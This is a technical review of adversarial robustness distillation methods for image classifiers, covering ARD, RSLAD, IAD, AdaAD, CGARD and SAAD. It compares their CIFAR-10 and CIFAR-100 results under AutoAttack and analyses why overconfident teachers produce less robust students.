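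Most of the student's robustness comes from training on attacked images. The ordinary ResNet-18 teacher has no robustness to pass on, yet its ARD student reached 44.61% robust accuracy. An ordinary teacher's output on clean images is close to the correct label, so ARD with such a teacher is close to plain adversarial training. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, the student reached 50.22%, so the teacher's robustness added five or six points.

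In the ResNet-18 experiment, the student outperformed a teacher of the same architecture by almost seven points, but the teacher was weak. Zi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 to 83.38% clean accuracy and 49.11% accuracy under 20-step PGD, well above that teacher on both measures.

With better teachers and robustness measured by AutoAttack, distilling a ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 raises robust accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowers it. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021), ARD raised robust accuracy from 46.70% to 48.05% with an adversarially trained teacher and from 49.47% to 49.92% with a TRADES teacher. In the same kind of experiment in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the ARD student reached 46.61%, about a point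 less than the same network reached with adversarial training.

ARD's advantage for MobileNetV2 has held up better. The student of the TRADES WideResNet had 49.98% robust accuracy against PGD with 1,000 steps and 50.30% against PGD with 100 random restarts. Both attacks use the cross-entropy, so they could overstate robustness. Zi and colleagues later tested a MobileNetV2 trained by ARD under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 48.34%, compared with 46.32% after adversarial training and 47.17% after TRADES.

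Training partly on the correct labels reduces robustness less in ARD than in clean-image distillation. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, ARD's robust accuracy fell by four points when $\alpha$ was lowered from 1 to 0.95 and by nine when it was lowered to 0.9. Clean-image distillation from the robust ResNet-18 lost almost thirty points at 0.95. Using fewer attack steps during training has a similar effect to lowering $\alpha$. With four steps instead of ten, clean accuracy rose to 84.28% and robust accuracy fell to 46.49%. Goldblum and colleagues recommend this way of trading robustness for clean accuracy because it also shortens training.

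### Training time and Fast-ARD

ARD took 41.06 hours to train a MobileNetV2, as long as adversarial training and eight times as long as distillation on clean images (5.13 hours). A lab that already has a robust teacher can therefore use ARD to get a more robust student than adversarial training would produce in the same time.

To save training time, Goldblum and colleagues adapted free adversarial training into Fast-ARD, which trains on each batch $m$ times in a row and carries the perturbation over from one repeat to the next. Each repeat combines one attack step with one weight update, so the attack develops over the $m$ repeats without a separate attack loop. Fast-ARD makes $m$ times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

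Fast-ARD's time saving depends on getting the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from one backward pass. In the published pseudocode, however, the attack raises the cross-entropy, while the weight update lowers the distillation loss. One backward pass cannot differentiate two losses separately, so anyone reimplementing the method has to use a single loss for both or run a second pass.

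With $m = 4$, training took 5.15 hours and the student of the TRADES WideResNet had 83.51% clean and 37.07% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 13 points lower than with full ARD, but 14 points higher than with free adversarial training without a teacher (23.13%) and 15 points higher than with clean-image distillation from the same teacher. Clean-image distillation from the robust ResNet-18 gave a higher robust accuracy, 38.21%, in about the same time. This contradicts the statement by Goldblum and colleagues that Fast-ARD produced a more robust MobileNetV2 than any they had distilled on clean images.

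### The choice of attack and target

Like ARD, its successors alternate between attacking images and training the student to copy soft labels on them. They differ in which loss the attack maximises and which output provides the soft labels.

| Method | The attack maximises | Target on the attacked image | Use of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | cross-entropy on the correct label | teacher's output on the clean image | in the attack |
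| RSLAD | divergence from the teacher's output on the clean image | teacher's output on the clean image | none |
| IAD | cross-entropy on the correct label | teacher's and student's own outputs on the clean image | in the attack and in a weight |
| AKD | cross-entropy on the correct label | mixture of the label and the teacher's output on the attacked image | in the attack and the target |
| AdaAD | divergence between teacher and student on the attacked image | teacher's output on the attacked image | none |

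Goldblum and colleagues had already tried several of these changes and rejected them. Adding a distillation term on clean images raised clean accuracy slightly but cut robust accuracy sharply. Letting the attack maximise the KL divergence lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The later methods combine the same changes in other ways and report gains, so it matters how each was tested.

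### RSLAD: removing the labels

Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), the method that Zi and colleagues propose, replaces every remaining label with the teacher's output:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big)$$

ARD uses the label $y$ in the attack and in the optional term for clean images. RSLAD replaces it with the teacher's soft label in both places and sets the temperature to 1. Because its formula doesn't contain $y$, RSLAD can train on unlabelled images as long as a robust teacher exists. ARD's attack lowers the probability of the correct class, whereas RSLAD's attack is designed to cause any departure from the teacher's probabilities, including a shift between two wrong classes.

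Zi and colleagues start this attack from a small random perturbation because the gradient can be zero at the clean image. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logits there is $p_S(x) - p_T(x)$, which is zero if the student already matches the teacher.

With a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as teacher and a ResNet-18 as student, RSLAD reached 51.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 49.19% for ARD. About half a point of the difference comes from RSLAD's longer training, since ARD reached 49.70% when it was also trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. From that baseline, switching only the attack to RSLAD's added 0.65 points, switching only the training loss added 0.24, and switching both added 1.79. Together the two changes added more than the sum of their separate gains, which may be why Goldblum and colleagues saw no benefit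 when they tried such changes with ARD's other settings.

Zi and colleagues also tested whether any soft label would do. They trained the same student with RSLAD on three kinds:

| Soft labels | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, best point in training (%) | AutoAttack, end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label with some probability spread evenly over the other classes | 85.67 | 47.88 | 43.92 |
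| Output of an ordinary teacher | 85.02 | 42.87 | 42.08 |
| Output of a robust teacher | 83.38 | 51.49 | 51.32 |

An ordinary teacher's labels were worse than labels smoothed by a fixed rule, so softness alone does not explain the benefit. The last column shows that the robust teacher's labels also reduced robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. The student lost four points by the end of training with smoothed labels, compared with 0.17 points with the robust teacher's labels.

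### IAD: partial trust in the teacher

Zhu and colleagues point out that a robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, but ARD trains on attacks against the student. They found that the teacher's accuracy on those images fell steadily as the student trained, because the student grew more robust and the examples that still fooled it became harder.

Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), makes the student rely partly on itself when the teacher does badly. In the version built on ARD, the loss is

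$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big) + \big(1 - p_{T,y}(x')^{\beta}\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big)$$

The second term is the one that TRADES uses, with the student's own output on the clean image as the target. Its weight depends on $p_{T,y}(x')$, the probability that the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which keeps the weight small. It is about 0.07 when the teacher's probability is 0.5, 0.21 when it is 0.1, and 0.37 when it is 0.01. For the first 60 passes through CIFAR-10 they switch this term off, since the student's own output is not yet worth copying. (Zi and colleagues describe a version in which the teacher's term shrinks as the student's grows.)

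The argument for IAD does not fully fit this loss, because ARD copies the teacher's output on the clean image. A teacher that fails on the attacked image can still supply a correct target. That failure may show that the image is hard, but it does not make the target less reliable. The problem Zhu and colleagues describe applies directly to methods that use the teacher's output on the attacked image.

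IAD's measured gains over ARD are small. For a ResNet-18 distilled into another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IAD raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.05% to 48.66% with an adversarially trained teacher, and from 49.92% to 50.17% with a TRADES teacher. Clean accuracy fell by about one point in both cases.

### AKD and AdaAD: the teacher's output on the attacked image

Adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), which Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) propose in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, keeps ARD's attack and trains the student on a mixture:

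$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x'),\; \beta\,p_T(x') + (1-\beta)\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label written as probabilities, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The attack looks for images on which the student fails. If the teacher fails on them too, its output is a wrong target, which $y$ partly corrects. This problem is clearest with an ordinary teacher. Maroto and colleagues found that RSLAD students of an ordinary teacher kept some robustness even with most of the weight on the teacher's soft labels, whereas AKD students did not. RSLAD takes the teacher's output from the clean image, where an ordinary teacher is usually right.

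Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), proposed by Huang and colleagues, moves the teacher to the attacked image in the attack as well as in the target:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x')\,\|\,p_S(x')\big)$$

The attack searches for the point near $x$ where the two networks disagree most, and training then reduces the disagreement there. That point does not have to be an adversarial example. If both networks misclassify an image in the same way, the divergence is zero and the attack looks elsewhere.

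Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes the student too smooth. ARD and RSLAD both train the student towards the same output at every point within the perturbation limit around an image, although a good classifier's probabilities vary a little over that region. AdaAD instead uses the teacher's output at each point as the target. Its full loss can include a second term that matches the student to the teacher on clean images, but Huang and colleagues leave this term out of their experiments.

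AdaAD's attack does need gradients through the teacher. With $J_S$ and $J_T$ for the derivatives of the student's and teacher's logits with respect to the pixels, the gradient that the attack follows is

$$J_S^{\top}\big(p_S(x') - p_T(x')\big) + J_T^{\top} v, \qquad v_i = p_{T,i}(x')\Big(\log\frac{p_{T,i}(x')}{p_{S,i}(x')} - \mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

RSLAD computes the teacher's output on the clean image, so that output stays constant during the attack and the second term is zero. Huang and colleagues confirm that AdaAD backpropagates through the teacher during the attack and that RSLAD does not. AdaAD therefore cannot use a teacher that returns only probabilities, or outputs stored in advance. It also takes a lot of computation, because each of the ten attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher. A WideResNet-34-10 requires about 70 times as much arithmetic as a MobileNetV2,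 so when the first teaches the second, the teacher accounts for nearly all of the attack's computation.

In return, AdaAD can search further from the clean image during training. Huang and colleagues raised the limit on training perturbations from 8/255 to 32/255. With ARD, RSLAD and the other methods, clean accuracy fell below 60% and robust accuracy below 40%, presumably because a fixed target is wrong for images altered that much. With AdaAD and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's own 51.79%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. With a more robust WideResNet-34-20 teacher, robust accuracy rose from 51.37% to 54.23%.

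### The methods under AutoAttack

Each of these papers reports that its own method does best, so comparisons by researchers who proposed none of the methods are useful. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) uses all five as baselines for a method that also matches input gradients. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four of them. The table shows their results alongside those of Zi and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. All figures are robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with a ResNet-18 student. The teachers are WideResNet-34-10 networks trained in different ways, except for the WideResNet-34-20 in the last column.

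| Method | Lee and colleagues | Zi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, 34-10 | Huang and colleagues, 34-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 56.94 | 53.08 | 54.33 | 51.79 | 57.71 |
| PGD training, no teacher | 41.12 | 45.83 | 48.04 | 47.69 | 47.69 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 47.09 | 49.23 | 47.63 | 49.21 | 49.21 |
| ARD | 49.49 | 49.19 | 50.01 | 48.62 | 48.07 |
| AKD | 48.04 | – | – | 48.37 | 49.26 |
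| IAD | 50.09 | 49.10 | 50.10 | 48.82 | 49.85 |
| RSLAD | 52.13 | 51.49 | 51.49 | 48.45 | 48.66 |
| AdaAD | 52.79 | – | 52.02 | 50.06 | 51.37 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, every form of distillation gave higher robust accuracy than both kinds of training without a teacher. RSLAD and AdaAD beat ARD by 2.6 and 3.3 points, respectively. AdaAD's clean accuracy was only slightly lower than ARD's (84.74%, compared with 85.04%), while RSLAD's was about 1.5 points lower (83.59%).

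The 8.4-point gap between PGD training and ARD in the first column exaggerates what distillation adds, because PGD training scored four to seven points higher in the other studies. One possible cause of this difference is robust overfitting, which lowered the PGD baseline from 45.83% to 43.64% by the end of training in Zi and colleagues' experiments. TRADES, a stronger baseline that needs no teacher, matched ARD in Zi and colleagues' experiments and beat it in both of Huang and colleagues'. ARD's advantage over good adversarial training is therefore uncertain for a ResNet-18.

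RSLAD's results vary most. It led ARD by 1.5 to 2.6 points in three studies but was level with it in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments dropped RSLAD's clean-image term by setting $\alpha$ to 1 and trained for 200 passes instead of 300, so AdaAD's lead over RSLAD there is probably too large. AdaAD led RSLAD by only about half a point in the comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

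Differences in training could easily explain such a small lead. With the same WideResNet-34-20 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, AdaAD scored 51.37% in Huang and colleagues' experiments and 52.43% in a later run in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. The order also changes with the dataset and the student. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RSLAD beat AdaAD on CIFAR-100 with both a ResNet-18 (28.00% against 27.80%) and a MobileNetV2 (26.94% against 25.55%), while Lee and colleagues found AdaAD ahead on the same dataset with a ResNet-18. The choice of teacher also matters, and a more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student.

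Melis and colleagues used a seven-layer convolutional network as both teacher and student to compare the simplest losses. At a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the ARD-style student 41.64% and the RSLAD student 42.38%. At 2/255 the ARD-style student did better than the RSLAD student, with 73.62% against 73.32%. They also tested clean-image distillation with AutoAttack, which the studies by Goldblum, Shao and Vaishnavi did not. A student trained on the same teacher's soft labels, but only on clean images, had 81.32% clean accuracy and 0.52% robust accuracy at 8/255. The training temperature was 1 throughout, so it did not cause this failure.

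### Teacher-favourable examples

ARD and RSLAD take the teacher's output from the clean image, while AdaAD takes it from the point where teacher and student disagree most. In 2026 Li and colleagues added another place to look: a nearby image on which the teacher does at least as well as on the clean one. Their method, collaboratively guided adversarial robust distillation (CGARD), searches for two altered images within the same perturbation limit. One, $x'_S$, is an attack on the student. The other, $x''_T$, must not raise the teacher's cross-entropy above its value on the clean image. Ten gradient steps move both images to increase the divergence between the student's output on $x'_S$ and the teacher's on $x''_T$. If a step breaks the constraint, the teacher's image returns to the clean one. The student then trains on both of the teacher's outputs:

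$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x''_T)\,\|\,p_S(x'_S)\big) + 0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x'_S)\,\|\,p_S(x'_S)\big)$$

The motivation is a bound on how far an attacker must move an image to change the teacher's decision. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct logit over the highest wrong one. If no logit can change by more than $L$ times the size of the perturbation, the lead shrinks by at most $2L$ times that size, since the correct logit can fall while the wrong one rises. Changing the decision therefore takes a perturbation of at least $\gamma/(2L)$. A lower cross-entropy guarantees a larger lead, which raises this minimum. The bound shows that the teacher's output at $x''_T$ is hard to change, but not that the student learns more from it.

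With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, CGARD reached 52.46% under AutoAttack, 0.44 points (44 of the 10,000 test images) above AdaAD, but lost 1.32 points of clean accuracy. With a MobileNetV2 student, and on CIFAR-100, it beat the best earlier method by 0.49 to 0.72 points. With only one of the two loss terms, it reached about 51.8%, slightly less than AdaAD. The search method mattered more, since robust accuracy fell to 51.01% when Li and colleagues fixed the teacher's image before attacking the student. Unlike RSLAD, CGARD needs labels for the constraint and gradients through the teacher for the search.

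### Many student sizes from one training run

All these methods train one student at a time, so a company that wants robust classifiers for fifty kinds of device, each with different memory and computation limits, would have to repeat the adversarial training fifty times. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains one large network that contains all the students. Each student uses some of the network's layers and channels and shares their weights with other students, which allows more than $10^{19}$ different students.

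Training starts with the full network, which learns by TRADES and then serves as the teacher. Smaller students then train in three stages with the RSLAD loss. The first stage varies only the width of the layers, the second varies width and depth, and the third also varies the size of each block's inner layers. The order matters because students of very different sizes interfere with one another when they share weights. When Mousavi and colleagues sampled all sizes at random from the start, the best student's clean accuracy was about 13 points lower than with staged training.

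To choose a student for a device, they measure 2,000 students, train a small network to predict a student's accuracy and robustness from its dimensions, and search for the best student within a limit on computation. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the student they found in a ResNet-50-style network had 54.2% robust accuracy, compared with 52.6% for a ResNet-50 trained separately with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, the student they found did slightly worse than the ResNet-50, with 25.9% against 26.5%. They did not report AutoAttack results for these students, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

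Mousavi and colleagues report a 60-fold saving in computation for fifty devices. That would mean the whole procedure takes less computation than a single RSLAD run, even though it trains for 660 passes through the data and Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300. Avoiding repeated runs cannot explain the whole saving. The saving should still be large, because most of the computation no longer grows with the number of devices.

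### Distillation for certified robustness

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes a correct decision. Adversarially trained networks do badly on this measure because proofs about them take too long. Melis and colleagues ran a verifier on ten images for each of their robust teachers, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and it proved none of the images safe.

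Networks become easier to verify if training includes bounds that are simple to compute. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each activation. If two activations each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for their difference, even if the two are always equal and the true difference is zero. The ranges are therefore safe but too wide, and they widen with every layer. A loss built on them covers every possible attack but greatly reduces clean accuracy.

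AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, adds this loss to the ARD term:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The ranges give the smallest lead that the correct class can have over each other class, and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy computed from these leads. It uses the correct labels and no teacher. The ARD term preserves accuracy on clean and attacked images, and the IBP term makes the student's robustness provable.

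On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student had 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 64.60% certified for the best earlier method. At 8/255, it had 53.69% clean accuracy, almost twenty points below its teacher, and 35.84% certified accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, so its true robust accuracy at that limit is between 35.84% and 36.69%. Attack-based tests alone can't establish such a range for the ResNet-18 students above. A network with a specially designed architecture has reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 without distillation.

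Melis and colleagues also tested RSLAD's loss in place of ARD's, with the same teacher and verifier. Certified accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the two CIFAR-10 settings and on Tiny ImageNet. CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's features, reached 59.80% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT in the same test. But the original CC-DIST result at that limit was 64.60%, so much of the gap may come from the choice of teacher and settings.

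## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

The teachers in the comparisons above had robust accuracies between 51.79% and 57.71% under AutoAttack. Much more robust networks exist. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung tested whether they are better teachers. They distilled each of fifteen networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives four of their RSLAD results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The teachers are named after their first authors, and the numbers after "WideResNet" are depth and width.

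| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Student's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 |

The same ResNet-18 reached 46.46% when trained with TRADES and no teacher. The student of the most robust teacher in the table was therefore less robust than a network trained without a teacher, and eight points less robust than the student of the least robust teacher.

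### Robust saturation and the capacity gap

Zi and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in 2021 and named it robust saturation. They used RSLAD to distil six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's robustness rose with the size of the teacher up to a WideResNet-34-10, about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell. They concluded that a teacher can become too complex for a small student to learn from. Later papers call this explanation the capacity gap.

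Zi and colleagues' experiment confounds a teacher's size with its training method. They trained the four smaller teachers, up to the WideResNet-34-10, with TRADES, and took the two larger ones from another research group, which had trained them differently. The student's robustness began to fall exactly where the training method changed.

Lee and Chung's results suggest that teacher size is not the main cause. Four of their teachers were WideResNet-28-10 networks with 36 million parameters each, yet their students' averages over six distillation methods were 41.81%, 42.05%, 48.10% and 48.50%, a spread of almost seven points. Matching the teacher's size to the student's did not help either, since students averaged 45.37% with a ResNet-18 teacher, which had the same architecture as the student, and 50.20% with the Rebuffi network, which had about 24 times as many parameters.

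### Overconfident teachers and robust overfitting

The poor teachers have something else in common: they are very confident, even on attacked images. Lee and Chung measure confidence by the entropy of the output probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. They attacked each student on the training images and ran its teacher on the results. The Bartoldson and Gowal networks had low entropy on most of these images, whereas the entropies of the Rebuffi and Chen networks were higher and more spread out. High entropy did not mean that a teacher was wrong. Even on the fifth of the images where their entropy was highest, the Bartoldson and Gowal networks classified more than 94% correctly.

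Distillation from such confident teachers should resemble adversarial training without a teacher, as ARD with an ordinary teacher did. The figures match this closely. PGD training alone brought the ResNet-18 to 40.85%, and ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AKD with the Gowal teacher all gave between 40.57% and 40.95%. On these figures, the Gowal teacher neither helped nor harmed the student compared with plain PGD training.

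Distillation from the two confident teachers did not prevent robust overfitting. The students' robust test accuracy usually peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data. By the end of training, at 200 passes, the students of the two confident teachers had lost 5.44 and 7.01 points, while the students of the other two teachers had lost 0.2 points or less.

Lee and Chung connect confidence to overfitting through what they call adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's output on attacked images depends on the particular images it was trained on. They split the training set at random into two halves, distil a student on each, attack both students on the same test image and compare their outputs $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ with the normalised geometric mean of the two, $\bar y$:

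$$\text{adversarial variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y_j)\big]$$

The expected cross-entropy under attack is the sum of this variance, the error of the average prediction $\bar y$, and a term for uncertainty in the labels. High variance therefore raises the loss on new images even when the average prediction is good.

To test whether confidence causes the variance, they mixed the correct label into the Rebuffi teacher's output in increasing proportions. Variance rose steadily with the proportion, and students with higher variance overfitted more. This is the most convincing evidence for their explanation, because the teacher, the student's architecture and the data stayed the same.

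### Attacks that move the student but not the teacher

Lee and Chung then ask why a teacher stays so confident on images that fool its student. Their answer is that the student's attacks barely affect it. Let $x'_S$ be an image altered to attack the student, and $x'_T$ the same image altered to attack the teacher. They call the image a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x'_S)\,\|\,p_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x'_S)\,\|\,p_T(x'_T)\big)$$

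An image is transferable if the student's attack brings the teacher's output at least as close to its output when attacked directly as to its output on the clean image. Suppose that with two classes the teacher returns (0.90, 0.10) on the clean image and (0.50, 0.50) when attacked directly. If the student's attack moves the output to (0.70, 0.30), its divergence is about 0.15 from the clean output and 0.08 from the directly attacked one, so the image is transferable. If the output only moves to (0.85, 0.15), the divergences are about 0.01 and 0.27, and the image is not transferable. The teacher does not have to misclassify an image for it to be transferable.

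| Teacher | Transferable training images (%) | Adversarial variance | Student's loss after its peak (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 98.1 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| Rebuffi | 67.7 | 0.027 | 0.20 |
| Bartoldson | 19.9 | 0.083 | 5.44 |
| Gowal | 14.9 | 0.306 | 7.01 |

Across all fifteen teachers, students tended to be more robust when the share of transferable images was higher. Lee and Chung regard the lack of such images as a central cause of failed distillation, but causation could also run the other way, because a more robust student may produce attacks that affect other robust networks more. The share depends on the student as well as the teacher. When Lee and Chung kept the Gowal teacher and trained the student against stronger attacks, both the share and the student's robust accuracy rose.

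Another difficulty is that these measurements used RSLAD, whose target is the teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher's response to the student's attack therefore never enters the loss, and the share of transferable images can only be a sign of some other property of the teacher, such as its confidence on clean images. AdaAD takes its target from the attacked image, so the teacher's response affects the student directly.

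### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), Lee and Chung's remedy, gives transferable images more weight. Applying the test itself would mean attacking the teacher on every image, which is expensive for a large network. SAAD uses the teacher's entropy on the student's attacked image $x'_i$ instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p_T(x'_i)\big)\, L_i$$

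Here $L_i$ is the loss of an existing method on image $i$. Lee and Chung use IGDM, which adds input-gradient matching to AdaAD. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1%, the weight is about 0.008. If it gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, the weight is about 0.90, more than a hundred times as large.

Entropy is a rough substitute for the test. With the Gowal teacher, a randomly chosen transferable image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also prove that the left side of the test exceeds the right by at least $H(p_T(x'_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest class probability in $p_T(x'_T)$. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so this bound is never above zero. Lee and Chung acknowledge that it can be useless for overconfident teachers, whose $m$ is tiny,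 but it is useless for every teacher, so the case for entropy weighting rests on the experiments.

Compared with plain IGDM, SAAD raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 44.94% to 50.34% with the Bartoldson teacher and from 44.76% to 50.35% with the Gowal teacher. The weighting accounts for only part of the gain, because SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, which by itself reduces robust overfitting. With the Gowal teacher, weight averaging alone raised IGDM's robust accuracy to 48.18%, more than half of the gain. Lee and Chung do not report this comparison for the Bartoldson teacher.

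The teacher's response to the attack seems to matter. When the weights came from the teacher's entropy on clean images, the students reached only 48.11% with the Bartoldson teacher and 47.85% with the Gowal teacher, both more than two points below SAAD.

A variant, SAAD-C, adds distillation on clean images, mainly those on which the teacher is confident. With the Bartoldson teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points. The weight of the extra term has to be chosen carefully, because with the Gowal teacher, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cut robust accuracy from 49.72% to 42.65%.

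SAAD is most useful to someone who cannot choose the teacher. With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher, also by Chen, plain IGDM reached 52.55% and SAAD reached 52.69%. Switching to this teacher improved the student more than keeping a confident teacher and reweighting the images.

### Training images that a small student cannot learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung describe the lack of transferable images as a symptom and look for the cause in the training data. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, with ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the first table. They kept each network at its peak robust test accuracy, before robust overfitting set in, and attacked it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An image is robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify it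 under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Larger networks have fewer unlearnable images, which suggests that the limit lies in the student and not in faulty images. (The two figures for the WideResNet-34-10 also appear in the paper's results for CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend holds without them.)

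The counts may overstate what large networks can learn, because a network can also classify a training image correctly by memorising it. For the WideResNet-34-10, 2,608 images were unlearnable under PGD training and 9,682 under ARD with the Chen teacher. The architecture can evidently fit most of those 9,682 images, but training with an uncertain teacher does little to make it fit them.

Lee and Chung next tested whether a network gains anything from fitting its unlearnable images. They shuffled the labels of those images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of equally many learnable images, test accuracy fell sharply. The network had therefore memorised the unlearnable images without learning anything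 from them that helped on new ones.

Memorisation of this kind reduces robustness but leaves clean accuracy largely intact. Between its peak robustness and the end of PGD training, the ResNet-18 became vulnerable to attack on about 10% of the test images. It still classified more than 95% of those images correctly without an attack.

The choice of teacher mattered much more at a perturbation limit where many training images were unlearnable. At 2/255, only 38 images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18, and the students of the four teachers were within two percentage points of one another in robust accuracy. At 8/255, 5,217 images were unlearnable, and the students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.85% with the Gowal teacher to 55.47% with the Chen teacher.

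### A two-layer model of good and bad teachers

Lee and Chung prove that this mechanism occurs in a simplified model. Each input $X$ consists of several patches, which are vectors of length $d$, and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One patch carries the signal. It equals $\alpha y u$ in a learnable example and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches are random noise. The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors $w_r$:

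$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3, \qquad \langle w_r, v\rangle = 0$$

The sign of $f(X)$ gives the predicted class. The second condition prevents the student from responding to $v$, so an unlearnable example is only noise to the student.

There are two teachers, both robust and both confident on learnable examples. The "bad" teacher also responds to $v$ and is confident and correct on unlearnable examples. The "good" teacher does not respond to $v$ and gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable examples.

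By the theorem, with high probability, the student learns $u$ from either teacher, but its error under attack on new learnable examples tends to zero with the good teacher and is at least about one half with the bad one. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way if the training set contains unlearnable examples, and succeeds if it contains none.

The proof turns on one derivative. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $s$ the student's probability for it on the attacked example. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's margin $y f(X)$ is $s - q$, so training raises the margin whenever $s$ is below $q$. The argument runs as follows:

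1. All learnable examples push the weights in the same direction, $u$. Their noise patches point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the effects of the noise do not add up. The student therefore learns $u$ first.
2. On learnable examples, $s$ then approaches $q$, which is close to 1. The derivative shrinks, and these examples stop changing the weights much.
3. On unlearnable examples the margin is still near zero, so $s$ is about one half. With the good teacher $q$ is also one half, and there is almost no push. With the bad teacher $q$ is close to 1, and training keeps trying to raise the margin.
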